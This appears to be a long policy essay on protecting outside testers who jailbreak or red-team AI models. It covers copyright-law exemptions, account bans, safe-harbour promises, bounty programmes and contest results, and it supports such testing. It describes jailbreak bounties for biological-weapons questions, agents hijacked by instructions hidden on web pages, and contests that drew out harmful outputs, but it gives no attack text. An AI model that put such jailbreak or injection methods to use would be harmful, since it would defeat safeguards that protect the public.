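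The Register, Shira Perlmutter, agreed with supporters that the research was socially important and probably did not infringe copyright. She narrowed the request to generative AI systems that people use online, but still recommended refusing the exemption. Her first reason was that the developers' control over their own services caused the harm, and an exemption from section 1201 would not reopen a closed account or cancel a contract. Her second was that the research probably didn't violate section 1201 anyway. Someone who words a prompt to get past a chatbot's filter gets a different answer, but it is unclear whether they gain access to any copyrighted work, because other software sits between the user and the model.

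Another problem with the wording that supporters proposed was that it would have protected research on someone else's computer only if the owner or operator had authorised it. But testers complained that developers did not authorise their research, and those who had permission would not need an exemption.

Perlmutter also used some of the supporters' own evidence against them. Longpre and colleagues had written that testers favoured Meta's Llama models partly because nobody could close their account for testing a downloaded copy. They took this as a sign that account bans were distorting research, but Perlmutter concluded that section 1201 wasn't what was stopping testers, because they could work freely on models with similar filters as long as no company controlled their access. Both readings are sensible, and together they suggest that bans are a bigger obstacle than copyright law.

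The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, had favoured an exemption modelled on the one for security research. In Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Copyright Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, explains that NTIA tends to consider policy, while her office considers what section 1201 authorises it to do. The Librarian accepted all of Perlmutter's recommendations in October 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The same round did help some scholars by making it easier for them to analyse large collections of books and films by computer, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

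In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which was on the losing side, welcomed the refusal's statement that common methods of testing AI do not violate section 1201. The Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the office to confirm this. A developer that sued a tester under section 1201 would now have to explain why the government's copyright specialists were wrong. Courts could still disagree with the specialists, and Perlmutter called the evidence about which works testers gain access to "thin". NTIA later agreed with the Librarian that section 1201 was a poor tool for settling policy on new technologies.

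In the round now under way, Blaze and Bellovin's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* asked the U.S. Copyright Office to keep the exemption for security research. The office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports that on 28 October 2026 the Register announced plans to renew every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will need a full review. Security researchers should therefore keep theirs until October 2030. The office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first evidence. The deadline for new petitions was 24 August, so AI testers who missed it will have to wait about three years for another chance, though on Perlmutter's reasoning a new exemption might not have helped them much.

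### Have these threats reduced testing?

Many testers say they fear the consequences of their work. Tim Boucher, an independent researcher, wrote in support of the copyright exemption that the lack of a clear legal safe harbour had a "real chilling effect" on work like his. In informal conversations with people in their field, Longpre and colleagues found that the risk of losing an account deterred some from testing. Others chose safer subjects, such as a model's text when its images might have revealed worse flaws. Some shared their findings only with close contacts, or delayed publishing, because they did not know what the developer would accept.

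The paper acknowledges that these conversations were not a survey of a representative group. They left out anyone who had given up on this research or never started, so they could easily understate the deterrent effect. On the other hand, people campaigning for legal protection have reason to remember the cases that support it.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for such protection. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) told the Copyright Office that this large number of signatures showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The signatures show that the concern is widespread, but not how many tests were abandoned, since someone can sign the letter and keep jailbreaking models.

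Software security has better surveys, though they have a similar weakness. In a survey published in 2016 by a group that NTIA had convened, 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action was a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a vulnerability. Yet 92% said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. The question about legal threats applied to researchers who had already found a flaw, so it bears more on whether they report flaws than on whether they look for them. Fear of legal action might reduce the number of reports without reducing the amount of testing.

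For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked companies for explicit permission to test their products, to see whether the answer depended on who was asking. They separately surveyed researchers about legal threats. The permission requests show how companies behave, which is more direct evidence than asking researchers how they feel, but they don't show how many tests people would have carried out if the law had been different.

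The closest thing to a measurement of deterrence in AI is testers' shift towards certain models. According to Longpre and colleagues, most outside testing in early 2024 involved either Meta's Llama models or models from OpenAI, whose enforcement was often lax. This is the pattern we would expect if account bans deter testers. But OpenAI's models were also the most widely used, and Llama could be downloaded and examined in detail, so testers might have chosen the same models even without account bans.

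Many people have ignored the terms. By March 2024, researchers had published dozens of attacks on commercial chatbots, mostly under their own names. One study that supporters of the copyright exemption cited tried jailbreaks in 13 "forbidden scenarios", such as fraud and malware, taken directly from OpenAI's usage policy. The amount of published work suggests that the ban did not stop most academics from testing.

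However, a count of papers could miss the most important effect, which is testers switching to safer subjects. Suppose 100 researchers each plan to test one model and publish one paper. Ten plan to test whether the model helps with biological weapons, and the rest plan to look for rude or biased answers. If fear of a ban made those ten study rude answers instead, there would still be 100 papers, but nobody outside the developers would be testing for the most dangerous flaw. The reports of testers choosing safer subjects suggest something like this happens, though they don't show how often.

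Researchers could measure whether terms of service deter testing by comparing how much testing occurs before and after a developer changes its terms. Midjourney, for instance, added penalties for research into copyright infringement, according to Longpre and colleagues. If published tests of Midjourney for plagiarism then fell while tests of rival image generators did not, fear of the new terms would be a likely cause. But testers might also have lost interest once the flaw was well known, so researchers would need to study several such changes.

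### The developers' case for the ban

Developers need rules against jailbreaking because some jailbreakers want to do harm. Closing accounts is one of the few defences that work against a technique the developer hasn't yet learned to block, and it's easier to justify when the terms clearly forbid what the user did. Longpre and colleagues accept that the rules exist to deter malicious users. But rules can deter them without forbidding all outside testing. Cohere's policy allowed attacks by people who reported the results, and the company could still act against those who kept the results for themselves.

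It is also easy to pretend to be a researcher. Suppose a developer's systems flag 1,000 accounts for attempted jailbreaks, and 50 belong to genuine testers. If the developer let everyone who claimed to be doing research continue, the users of the other 950 would soon learn to make that claim. Even a careful review that cleared 90% of the genuine testers and only 5% of the others would let through 45 testers and about 48 impostors.

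The number of impostors matters much more for some subjects than for others. Getting a chatbot to swear does no harm, so a developer can be lenient with anyone who claims to be testing for that. But an impostor who gets a working recipe for a nerve agent keeps it even if the developer closes the account an hour later, and checking afterwards whether the person filed a report, as a good-faith tester would, doesn't undo the harm. For the most dangerous subjects, developers are therefore right to want to know who is testing before the test begins. That doesn't justify slow or arbitrary approval. Longpre and colleagues describe programmes for researchers that often failed to tell applicants they had been rejected, and a strong impression among testers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

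The last argument is that developers hardly ever sue, which appears to be true. The lawsuits and legal threats that Longpre and colleagues describe come mostly from computer security and social media, and their main example from generative AI is OpenAI's allegation against *The New York Times*. If the chance of a $500,000 lawsuit is one in 10,000, its expected cost is only $50, and a well-informed tester should worry much more about losing their account. But testers can't easily find out the chance, and it may be low partly because they avoid the tests most likely to provoke a lawsuit. The rarity of lawsuits also doesn't help testers whose accounts the developer has closed.

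## What does a safe harbour change?

A developer that promises not to sue testers can still close their accounts, so Longpre and colleagues proposed two separate promises in 2024. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer agrees not to sue good-faith testers. Under a technical safe harbour, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. If it suspends an account anyway, it offers a fair appeal and restores access if the tester was doing genuine research.

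### The two promises

In the template for the legal promise, the developer agrees not to bring a copyright claim against a tester for getting past a filter. The developer also treats the research as authorised under the CFAA, the computer misuse law, and waives any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sues the tester, the developer will make it known that the tester acted in good faith.

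In return, testers must test only the systems the developer has listed, report flaws promptly and leave other people's data alone. They must also keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They may look for any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, so the promise covers jailbreaks as well as conventional security flaws.

Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the developer must not be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith. A developer is most tempted to accuse a tester of bad faith when the finding is embarrassing, which is also when the tester most needs protection. Under their proposal, a tester who followed the rules could show afterwards that they had done so, in court if necessary.

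The technical promise is harder to keep, because researchers and attackers both send forbidden requests and the developer has to tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues suggest a register where testers would give their name, institution, account key, sensitive topics and dates before starting. The developer can suspend a flagged account that isn't on the register. If the account is on the register, the developer checks that the tester belongs to a recognised institution, that the requests fit the stated topics and dates, and that the tester hasn't broken the disclosure rules. A developer that still has doubts can suspend the account and contact the tester's supervisor. The tester can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide.

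Alternatively, universities and non-profits could decide who gets a research account and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Leaving these decisions to outside institutions would save the developer some work and make favouritism less likely. But a university responsible for misuse has good reason to reject the riskiest projects, which may include the most valuable tests.

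Both arrangements favour people backed by an institution. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, gives no affiliation in the paper, so he would probably fail the register's first check. The technical promise depends largely on who testers are, unlike the legal promise, which depends on their conduct.

### What a company cannot promise

A company can authorise access to its own systems and give up its legal claims, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Its authorisation still helps, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove unauthorised access if the owner had publicly allowed the test. A company can also choose not to involve the police, as GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises to do for good-faith violations of its bounty policy.

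A company cannot make it legal to possess an illegal image. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidelines for testing whether models produce illegal content, and create safe harbours where appropriate. They note that guaranteeing such protection may require legislation.

A promise also covers only the company's own systems, but many people use AI models through another firm's product. For example, a tester might find a prompt that gets a travel company's booking assistant, which runs on Claude, to help with hacking.

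| What could happen to the tester | Who can rule it out |
|---|---|
| The travel company closes their account or sues | The travel company |
| Anthropic closes their own Claude account or sues | Anthropic |
| A prosecutor charges them with computer misuse | Prosecutors, though authorisation from the companies would help the tester |
| The assistant produces something illegal to possess | Legislators |

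Anthropic can't remove the first risk. Anthropic (2026) excluded systems run by other companies from the disclosure policy it closed to new reports in May, and told testers to follow those companies' disclosure rules. OpenAI (2026) similarly requires testers in its safety bounty who look for risks in MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, to comply with the terms of any third parties involved. If those terms forbid testing, OpenAI's permission is not enough.

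The tester's safest course is to try the prompt in their own Claude account and, if it works there, report it to Anthropic. But the flaw may depend on the instructions that the travel company gave its assistant, in which case the tester would need permission from the company, which may never have heard of a safe harbour. The company might also reasonably be annoyed, since the hacking requests would reach Anthropic through its account and could make it look responsible for them.

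### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

As of November 2025, OpenAI's bounty policy promises safe harbour for "model issues research". Its list of model issues includes jailbreaks, although the bounty doesn't pay for them. The policy also takes precedence over any conflicting agreement, so it should override the ban in OpenAI's terms of use on bypassing safety measures.

The bounty policy that Anthropic published in May 2026 is less clear. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and Anthropic asks testers to email them to a different address. The safe harbour protects people who research and disclose vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy", but the policy doesn't specify whether an emailed jailbreak qualifies. Anthropic generally presumes good faith if testers follow its guidelines, but reserves the final decision for itself, as it did when Longpre and colleagues criticised it in 2024. The safe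 harbour rules out legal action but doesn't mention account bans. If Anthropic changes the policy, the old version still applies to vulnerabilities that testers have already disclosed, which is a useful safeguard.

A jailbreak tester therefore has a clearer legal promise from OpenAI than from Anthropic. In an older review, which covered other developers as of early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Meta's safe harbour excluded jailbreaks. They found no safe harbour at Google, Inflection or Midjourney.

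### HackerOne's standard text

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over that research. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so it would not solve the problem with the travel assistant.

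HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance says the text covers tests for unintended outputs and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which is the protection a jailbreak tester needs. It also says a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, or withdraw protection after the event. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices and standards, but the guidance names no person or body to settle the dispute.

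HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour, which covers conventional security research, in every new programme, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Opting in doesn't change which systems or flaws a programme accepts, so a company could display the AI badge while listing jailbreaks as out of scope. A tester would then have to work out which one took precedence.

A company's policy wording can also conflict with its safe harbour badge. HackerOne's records marked Anthropic's old disclosure programme as protected by the conventional safe harbour, but Anthropic's policy still gave the company "sole determination" of whether a tester had acted in good faith, which HackerOne advises against.

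It is unclear whether any leading AI developer has adopted the new text. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but the AI safe harbour field is blank in the record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy. The blank field is weak evidence that Anthropic has declined, because the field for the conventional safe harbour is blank too. OpenAI runs the bounty described above on a rival platform, Bugcrowd, so it can't select HackerOne's option there, though it could copy the ideas.

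### What public rules protect

Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer is exempt if it has already shown that a model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. In return, they get much more access than customers do, including to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

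The code also asks signatories not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators they admit to test released models, if the evaluators meet certain conditions. This comes close to combining Longpre and colleagues' two promises, but it does not protect a stranger who jailbreaks the public version without applying first.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU also favour immunity for researchers who stay within an authorised disclosure scheme, according to Longpre and colleagues' paper on flaw reporting. Such immunity does little to protect a jailbreak tester if the developer's scheme excludes jailbreaks.

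*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discussed whether whistleblower protections should extend beyond employees to contractors and other third parties. It said that wider coverage could make companies more accountable but might also require them to set up more reporting channels and legal arrangements. It suggested borrowing the idea of good-faith reporting from computer security. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees who report serious risks, but it doesn't protect outside testers from lawsuits or bans.

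Federal law has no safe harbour designed for AI testers, although *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) called for one. HackerOne urged the Justice Department to extend its 2022 policy on good-faith security research to AI research (Cohen and Sherrets, *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*). Cohen, the company's chief legal officer, later presented HackerOne's own framework as a step the industry could take without waiting for the department (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

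### Does protection bring in more reports?

A Stanford HAI brief says that a safe harbour increases the scale, diversity and independence of evaluations, and HackerOne promises its customers that adopting one will improve testing. But HackerOne sells testing services, and neither supports its claim with counts of reports from before and after a company adopted a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues, whose work the brief summarises, acknowledge that the effects need more empirical study.

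HackerOne is probably best placed to run such a study, since it should know when each customer adopted its conventional safe harbour and how many reports followed. It would need to exclude companies that raised their bounties at the same time.

A single AI developer might receive too few jailbreak reports to show the effect of a safe harbour. Suppose a safe harbour raises the number of reports by 30%. A programme that got 20 reports a month would go from 240 in the year before to 312 in the year after, a rise that chance would rarely produce. A programme that got two a month would go from 24 to about 31, and chance would produce a rise that large about one time in six. Researchers would therefore have to pool about ten programmes of the smaller size, preferably ones that adopted a safe harbour at different times.

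Even a clear rise in reports wouldn't prove that people were doing more testing. Testers might be sending in jailbreaks they had already found but held back until reporting seemed safe. The developer would still benefit, but the rise would fade once testers had reported these older findings.

### Could access programmes do the job instead?

Many developers prefer to choose their testers. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI vets applicants for its red-teaming network, commissions the work and chooses which members do it, and some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. If 100 members each gave ten hours, the total would be 1,000 hours, about half a year's work for one full-time tester. A safe harbour doesn't limit testing in this way, because anyone who follows the rules can take part.

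Access programmes also give the developer more control over what the public learns. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that outsiders usually get non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of these assessments and what the assessors publish. Someone who tests the public product under a safe harbour doesn't need the developer to approve the research question first.

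But a safe harbour doesn't give testers any access that ordinary customers lack. If a chatbot refuses a request, for example, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. Testers may also need a version that stays the same long enough to repeat an experiment, and some can't afford thousands of prompts without free credits. Access programmes can solve all three problems, so they are worth having even if every developer adopts a safe harbour.

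Brundage and colleagues want protection for auditors too, provided the auditors follow established best practices. They also warn against leaving a gap in liability. An auditor who carelessly leaks a dangerous technique, for instance, shouldn't escape responsibility just because the audit was well meant.

### Would attackers hide behind it?

A safe harbour offers attackers very little. They rarely want to report the flaws they find, and a safe harbour that requires prompt reporting doesn't cover them if they keep those flaws secret.

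The technical promise is riskier, because an attacker who passes as a researcher gets more time to keep trying. The register makes it harder to pass as a researcher, because it requires an institution and a research plan in advance. Suppose again that 50 of the 1,000 accounts a developer flags belong to genuine testers. If 40 of the testers and five impostors are on the register, the developer has only 45 accounts to examine closely and can suspend the other 955. But ten of those 955 belong to genuine testers, who may be missing from the register because they have no institution to vouch for them.

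Five impostors are still too many for a subject such as nerve agents, so developers could require specific approval for the most dangerous tests and rely on appeals for the rest. They could also leave the usual filters on for registered accounts, which would limit what an impostor could get. Genuine testers also need those filters on to find out what an attacker would face.

### Does it matter if testers are rarely sued?

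Even if developers hardly ever sue testers, a clear safe harbour can save testers the cost of finding out their legal risk. The rarity of lawsuits is the other common objection to safe harbours, and it is a reasonable criticism of a promise that covers only lawsuits. Removing a one in 10,000 chance of a $500,000 lawsuit saves a tester just $50 on average, but an hour with a lawyer to find out the risk could cost several times that. If companies use a standard promise, testers also don't have to read a different policy for each one.

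The technical promise is worth far more to anyone who depends on an account. Suppose an academic has a 10% chance of a ban that would destroy $50,000 worth of work, an expected loss of $5,000. If an appeal restores nine out of ten wrongly suspended accounts within a month, and a month without access costs $4,000, the expected loss falls to 10% × (90% × $4,000 + 10% × $50,000) = $860. In this example, the technical promise, which developers seldom make, is worth over 80 times as much to the tester as the promise they make more often.

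A tester who doesn't trust either promise might prefer to report anonymously. Longpre and Appel want reporting systems to let testers withhold their names and still answer questions while the developer reproduces the flaw. Anonymity would help a tester who fears a lawsuit, but the developer may be able to identify them from the account they used.

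## Do bounties and contests bring in more reports?

Bounties and contests pay testers, which a safe harbour doesn't do and anonymity makes difficult, but they are fairly new for AI models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in its chatbot's answers, although Anthropic had already been rewarding a few testers by invitation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all advertise rewards for some flaws. Their terms are much easier to find than evidence on whether the money brings in reports they wouldn't otherwise have received.

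### What each design pays for

Organisers use four basic designs, each of which leaves some useful work unpaid:

| Design | Pays for | Leaves unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Open bounty | Each new, valid flaw within scope, from anyone | Failed searches, duplicates, anything out of scope |
| Invited bounty | The same, from testers the developer has accepted | Failed searches, and everything strangers find |
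| First-past-the-post prize | The first success at a set task | Near misses, and every later success |
| Timed contest | The best results by a deadline | Weaker results, and flaws found after the deadline |

A single programme can combine several of these. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from 23 April to 22 June. It offered $25,000 to the first accepted tester whose single prompt got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions. The prompt had to work in a fresh chat without setting off moderation. OpenAI could choose to give a smaller award to a tester who got four answers, but it didn't have to.

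A prize for only the first successful jailbreak suits a developer that just wants to know whether its safeguards can fail, but it is a poor way to find all the flaws in them. Once someone has won, a tester with a different jailbreak has no financial reason to report it, even though a fix for the winning jailbreak might not block the other. Anthropic's biology bounty avoids this problem by paying for each novel universal jailbreak.

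Invited bounties let a developer give testers more help. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted testers get free use of a model with the same safeguards as the company's most advanced public one, so they don't pay for failed attempts. They also see the harmful questions Anthropic wants them to try, which it could hardly publish.

The drawback is that applicants need a track record. Gray Swan runs contests that anyone can enter, and it found that the best tester on its original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Before competing there, he might have struggled to show the experience that OpenAI's application form asks for.

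### What developers offer now

The largest rewards are for flaws in ordinary software:

| Programme | Open to | Pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty (since April 2023) | Anyone | Vulnerabilities in its software | $172,000 |
| OpenAI safety bounty (since March 2026) | Anyone | Hijacked AI agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account bans | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology bounty (ongoing since July 2026) | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 |
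| Anthropic model safety bounty (terms of March 2026) | Accepted applicants | Novel universal jailbreaks in biology | $35,000 |
| Anthropic channel for hacking jailbreaks (since mid-2026) | Anyone | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None stated |
| Google AI bounty | Anyone | Harmful actions by AI agents, leaked user data, stolen models | $20,000 |
| Gray Swan contest (October to November 2026) | Anyone | Hijacked AI agents | A share of $300,000 |

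OpenAI has raised its security rewards twice. In March 2025, *Security on the Path to AGI* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that the top payout would rise from $20,000 to $100,000. In November 2026, the company more than quadrupled the average midpoint of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical flaw in a core product now normally earns up to $30,000, but an exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for a good report and for past work.

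The bonus for a good report is sensible because it pays testers to produce a reliable demonstration, which most bounties expect them to provide for free. OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for and topped up awards from the previous 30 days, so testers who expect another increase have less reason to delay reporting.

Someone who finds an exceptional security flaw in OpenAI's software can earn more than three times as much as someone who finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The gap doesn't prove that either reward is wrong, since a software flaw might expose every customer's data, but it is what we would expect from a company that sets rewards by its own losses rather than the public's.

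The safety bounty was OpenAI's first open programme for flaws that are not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take a definite step to fix them. Quinn, a journalist at the technology site DIGIT, reports that the maximum payment is $7,500.

Google's programme also excludes jailbreaks, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The programme scales its rewards by the importance of the product, so a flaw in Google's search engine earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, a note-taking tool. Neither of Anthropic's announcements of its channel for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking (Anthropic on the return of Fable 5, and Anthropic on the severity scale) mentions a reward.

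Rewards for universal jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024, $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 by March 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its biology reward to $50,000 and made the GPT-5.5 bounty a permanent private programme. But the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak has probably grown faster than the rewards. If that effort had grown 40-fold in Anthropic's bounty, as it did between the two models that Britain's AISI compared, testers would have earned about 94% less per hour at $35,000 than at $15,000.

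### What the programmes have produced

Hundreds of people signed up for OpenAI's security bounty and found 14 flaws within 24 hours of its launch in April 2023, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (Pringle, 2023). The program had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by late March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is an average of about 12 a month, fewer than the 14 found on the first day.

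The safety bounty has produced much less. The forum post counted six rewarded flaws by mid-2026, with a recent average payout of $250, the programme's minimum. (The post dates the programme to July 2025, so OpenAI may have run it quietly before the public launch.) According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but it's also possible that few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI is interpreting its scope narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it rejected or why.

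Anthropic has released better figures for tests of its classifiers. In its 2024 invitation-only bounty, testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours and sent in 113 reports, but found no universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic put a later version online for a week and challenged anyone to get answers to eight dangerous questions. It offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single universal jailbreak.

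According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in the challenge and sent more than 300,000 messages. Four teams passed every level: one with a universal jailbreak, one with a nearly universal one, and two with a collection of narrower ones. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in all, more than the $30,000 it had advertised. It also learned which general kinds of attack its classifiers handled badly.

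Contest entrants found in a week what the invited testers had not found in about two months. The two groups attacked different systems, so this is only weak evidence that public contests work better. The version the invited testers attacked refused far too many harmless requests, and Anthropic had made it less strict before the public contest.

The contest was also cheap for Anthropic. If each message took a minute, the participants put in 5,000 hours, and the $55,000 in prizes works out to $11 an hour. Four teams won all of the money, and everyone else was unpaid. Anthropic could not have hired 339 people with the relevant skills at that price. Most of them must have taken part for the challenge, the reputation or a small chance of a large prize.

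An outside bounty for Fable 5 ran for more than 1,000 hours before release and produced no universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. If every hour of testing had the same chance of success, we could be 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak takes at least 330 hours on average. At $35,000 a jailbreak, a tester could then expect to earn at most about $105 an hour, and perhaps far less. A good security consultant can probably earn that much without the risk of going unpaid.

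AISI's specialists got a jailbreak of Fable 5 working in single exchanges within hours, which suggests that a bounty's results depend more on who takes part than on how much time they spend. The bounty also provides little evidence about narrower jailbreaks, which Anthropic believes every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to.

Public contests on less well-defended models have produced far more reports, and one yielded 62,000 harmful behaviours. But these contests are also getting harder. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that when the company opened its Arena in September 2024, contestants could break some Chinese open-source models within minutes and usually those from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. Models are now much more robust, and contestants have to attack agents that browse the web and act for their users, for example by hiding instructions on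 a web page.

Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. About 15,000 have joined the Arena's chat server, and he thinks the number would be falling if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep them interested. The relaunched Arena therefore has year-round exercises for beginners, certificates to show employers, and a route into private testing work for the best participants. The $300,000 contest, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, is its largest so far. Gray Swan evidently doesn't expect prizes alone to produce new skilled testers, though the money helps bring existing ones back.

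### How much does higher pay increase supply?

The best estimates of how testers respond to pay come from ordinary software. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, studied bounty programmes on HackerOne. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate differences in pay that don't result from how many reports a company gets. A direct comparison of high-paying and low-paying programmes could make high pay look ineffective, because a company whose flaws are hard to find may have to pay more.

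Researchers studying bug bounties estimated a price elasticity of supply between 0.1 and 0.2, so a company that pays 10% more can expect only 1–2% more valid reports. They concluded that bounty hunters care about much besides money, and that companies with small budgets can still benefit from offering a bounty.

If the estimate held for a change as large as OpenAI's in November 2026, quadrupling the rewards would bring in 15–32% more valid reports. Suppose a programme gets 100 valid reports a year and pays $1,000 for each. After the rise, it would get between 115 and 132 and pay $4,000 for each. Its annual bill would go from $100,000 to around $500,000, and each additional report would cost between $13,000 and $24,000, because the company would also pay more for the 100 it would have received anyway. That could be well worth paying for a flaw that exposes every customer's data, but a waste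 of money for a minor one.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) helps explain why pay has so little effect. Maillart and colleagues also used HackerOne data, and found that as a hunter keeps searching one programme, the chance of finding another bug falls faster than the reward rises. Hunters therefore do better by moving to newly launched programmes, where the easy bugs remain. An older programme benefits mainly from attracting new people, who notice bugs that earlier hunters missed. The burst of reports on the first day of OpenAI's bounty fits this pattern.

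These results may not carry over to jailbreaks. An elasticity measures the response to a percentage change in price, but most jailbreaks currently earn nothing, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The first payment might have a much larger effect than a later increase. The estimate is also based on the number of valid reports, regardless of their severity. Higher pay could barely change that number while persuading a few specialists to spend three months on a serious flaw.

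AI models also change more often than most software. A new model or classifier brings new flaws, so each release may attract hunters as a new programme does. OpenAI seems to be using this, because its security bounty now includes short campaigns with separate bonuses for newly launched features.

Very few people can break the best-defended models, so if OpenAI raises its biology reward, it may simply attract testers who would otherwise have worked on Claude. OpenAI would then receive more reports and Anthropic fewer, with little or no gain for the public. An estimate based only on OpenAI's programme would leave out the drop in reports to Anthropic.

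OpenAI could fairly easily measure how testers respond to a larger bounty. It offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 from April, then $50,000 from 9 July until the model went out of scope on 27 July, so it could compare how many attempts testers made at each price. The comparison would be imperfect, because testers would have tried the easiest ideas first and GPT-5.6 was also drawing their attention by July, but it would be better evidence about jailbreaks than studies of website bugs.

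### Paying for harm and novelty

Bounties also do little to stop everyone from looking in the same place. Economists at ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim, have proposed a market that would. In Rehse, Valet and Walter, in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, a 2024 policy brief, they divide the work among four parties:

- **Testers** look for prompts that produce unwanted behaviour.
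- **Validators** check that the behaviour really is unwanted for the intended use, and judge how bad it is.
- **An organiser** recruits both groups and gives them access to the model.
- **The developer** supplies the model and pays for everything, but controls none of the others.

A tester's pay rises with how harmful and how new the flaw is. The tenth person to get a model to swear in roughly the same way would earn very little, while someone who found a new way to get weapons advice would earn a lot. Validators are needed because testers would otherwise grade their own work, as they did in some early exercises at AI companies.

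Rehse and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out unwanted behaviour completely, so their market, unlike most bounties, is meant to measure how much money or skill it takes to produce it. A regulator could then use that measure to set a standard, much as it does for the safety of other products. A developer would save money by testing its model thoroughly beforehand, since outsiders would find fewer flaws to be paid for. The market would thus make the developer bear part of the public's loss, which an ordinary bounty doesn't do. Rehse and colleagues suggest subsidies or cheap loans for small companies.

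The brief models the plan on financial audits, which companies pay outside firms to carry out. The plan's weak point is that developers would pay the organiser. An organiser that wants to be hired again has a reason to recruit mediocre testers or lenient validators, just as an auditor has a reason to overlook a client's odd accounts. A regulator could instead choose the organiser, or collect the money from developers and pay the organiser itself. The brief leaves open who the organiser should be.

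### Two experiments on novelty pay

The same economists tested the novelty payment in two preregistered experiments, recording their predictions in advance. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) describes the results, but it is an unfinished draft from September 2025. It gives 521 and 554 participants in one place and "over 200" in total in another, so its figures may change.

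The participants were ordinary Americans from an online panel, and their task was to get a small language model to produce harassing messages. Each had three chats with it. An automated filter scored every reply for harassment from 0 to 1. A second program gave each reply a novelty score based on how much its meaning differed from that of the most similar earlier reply.

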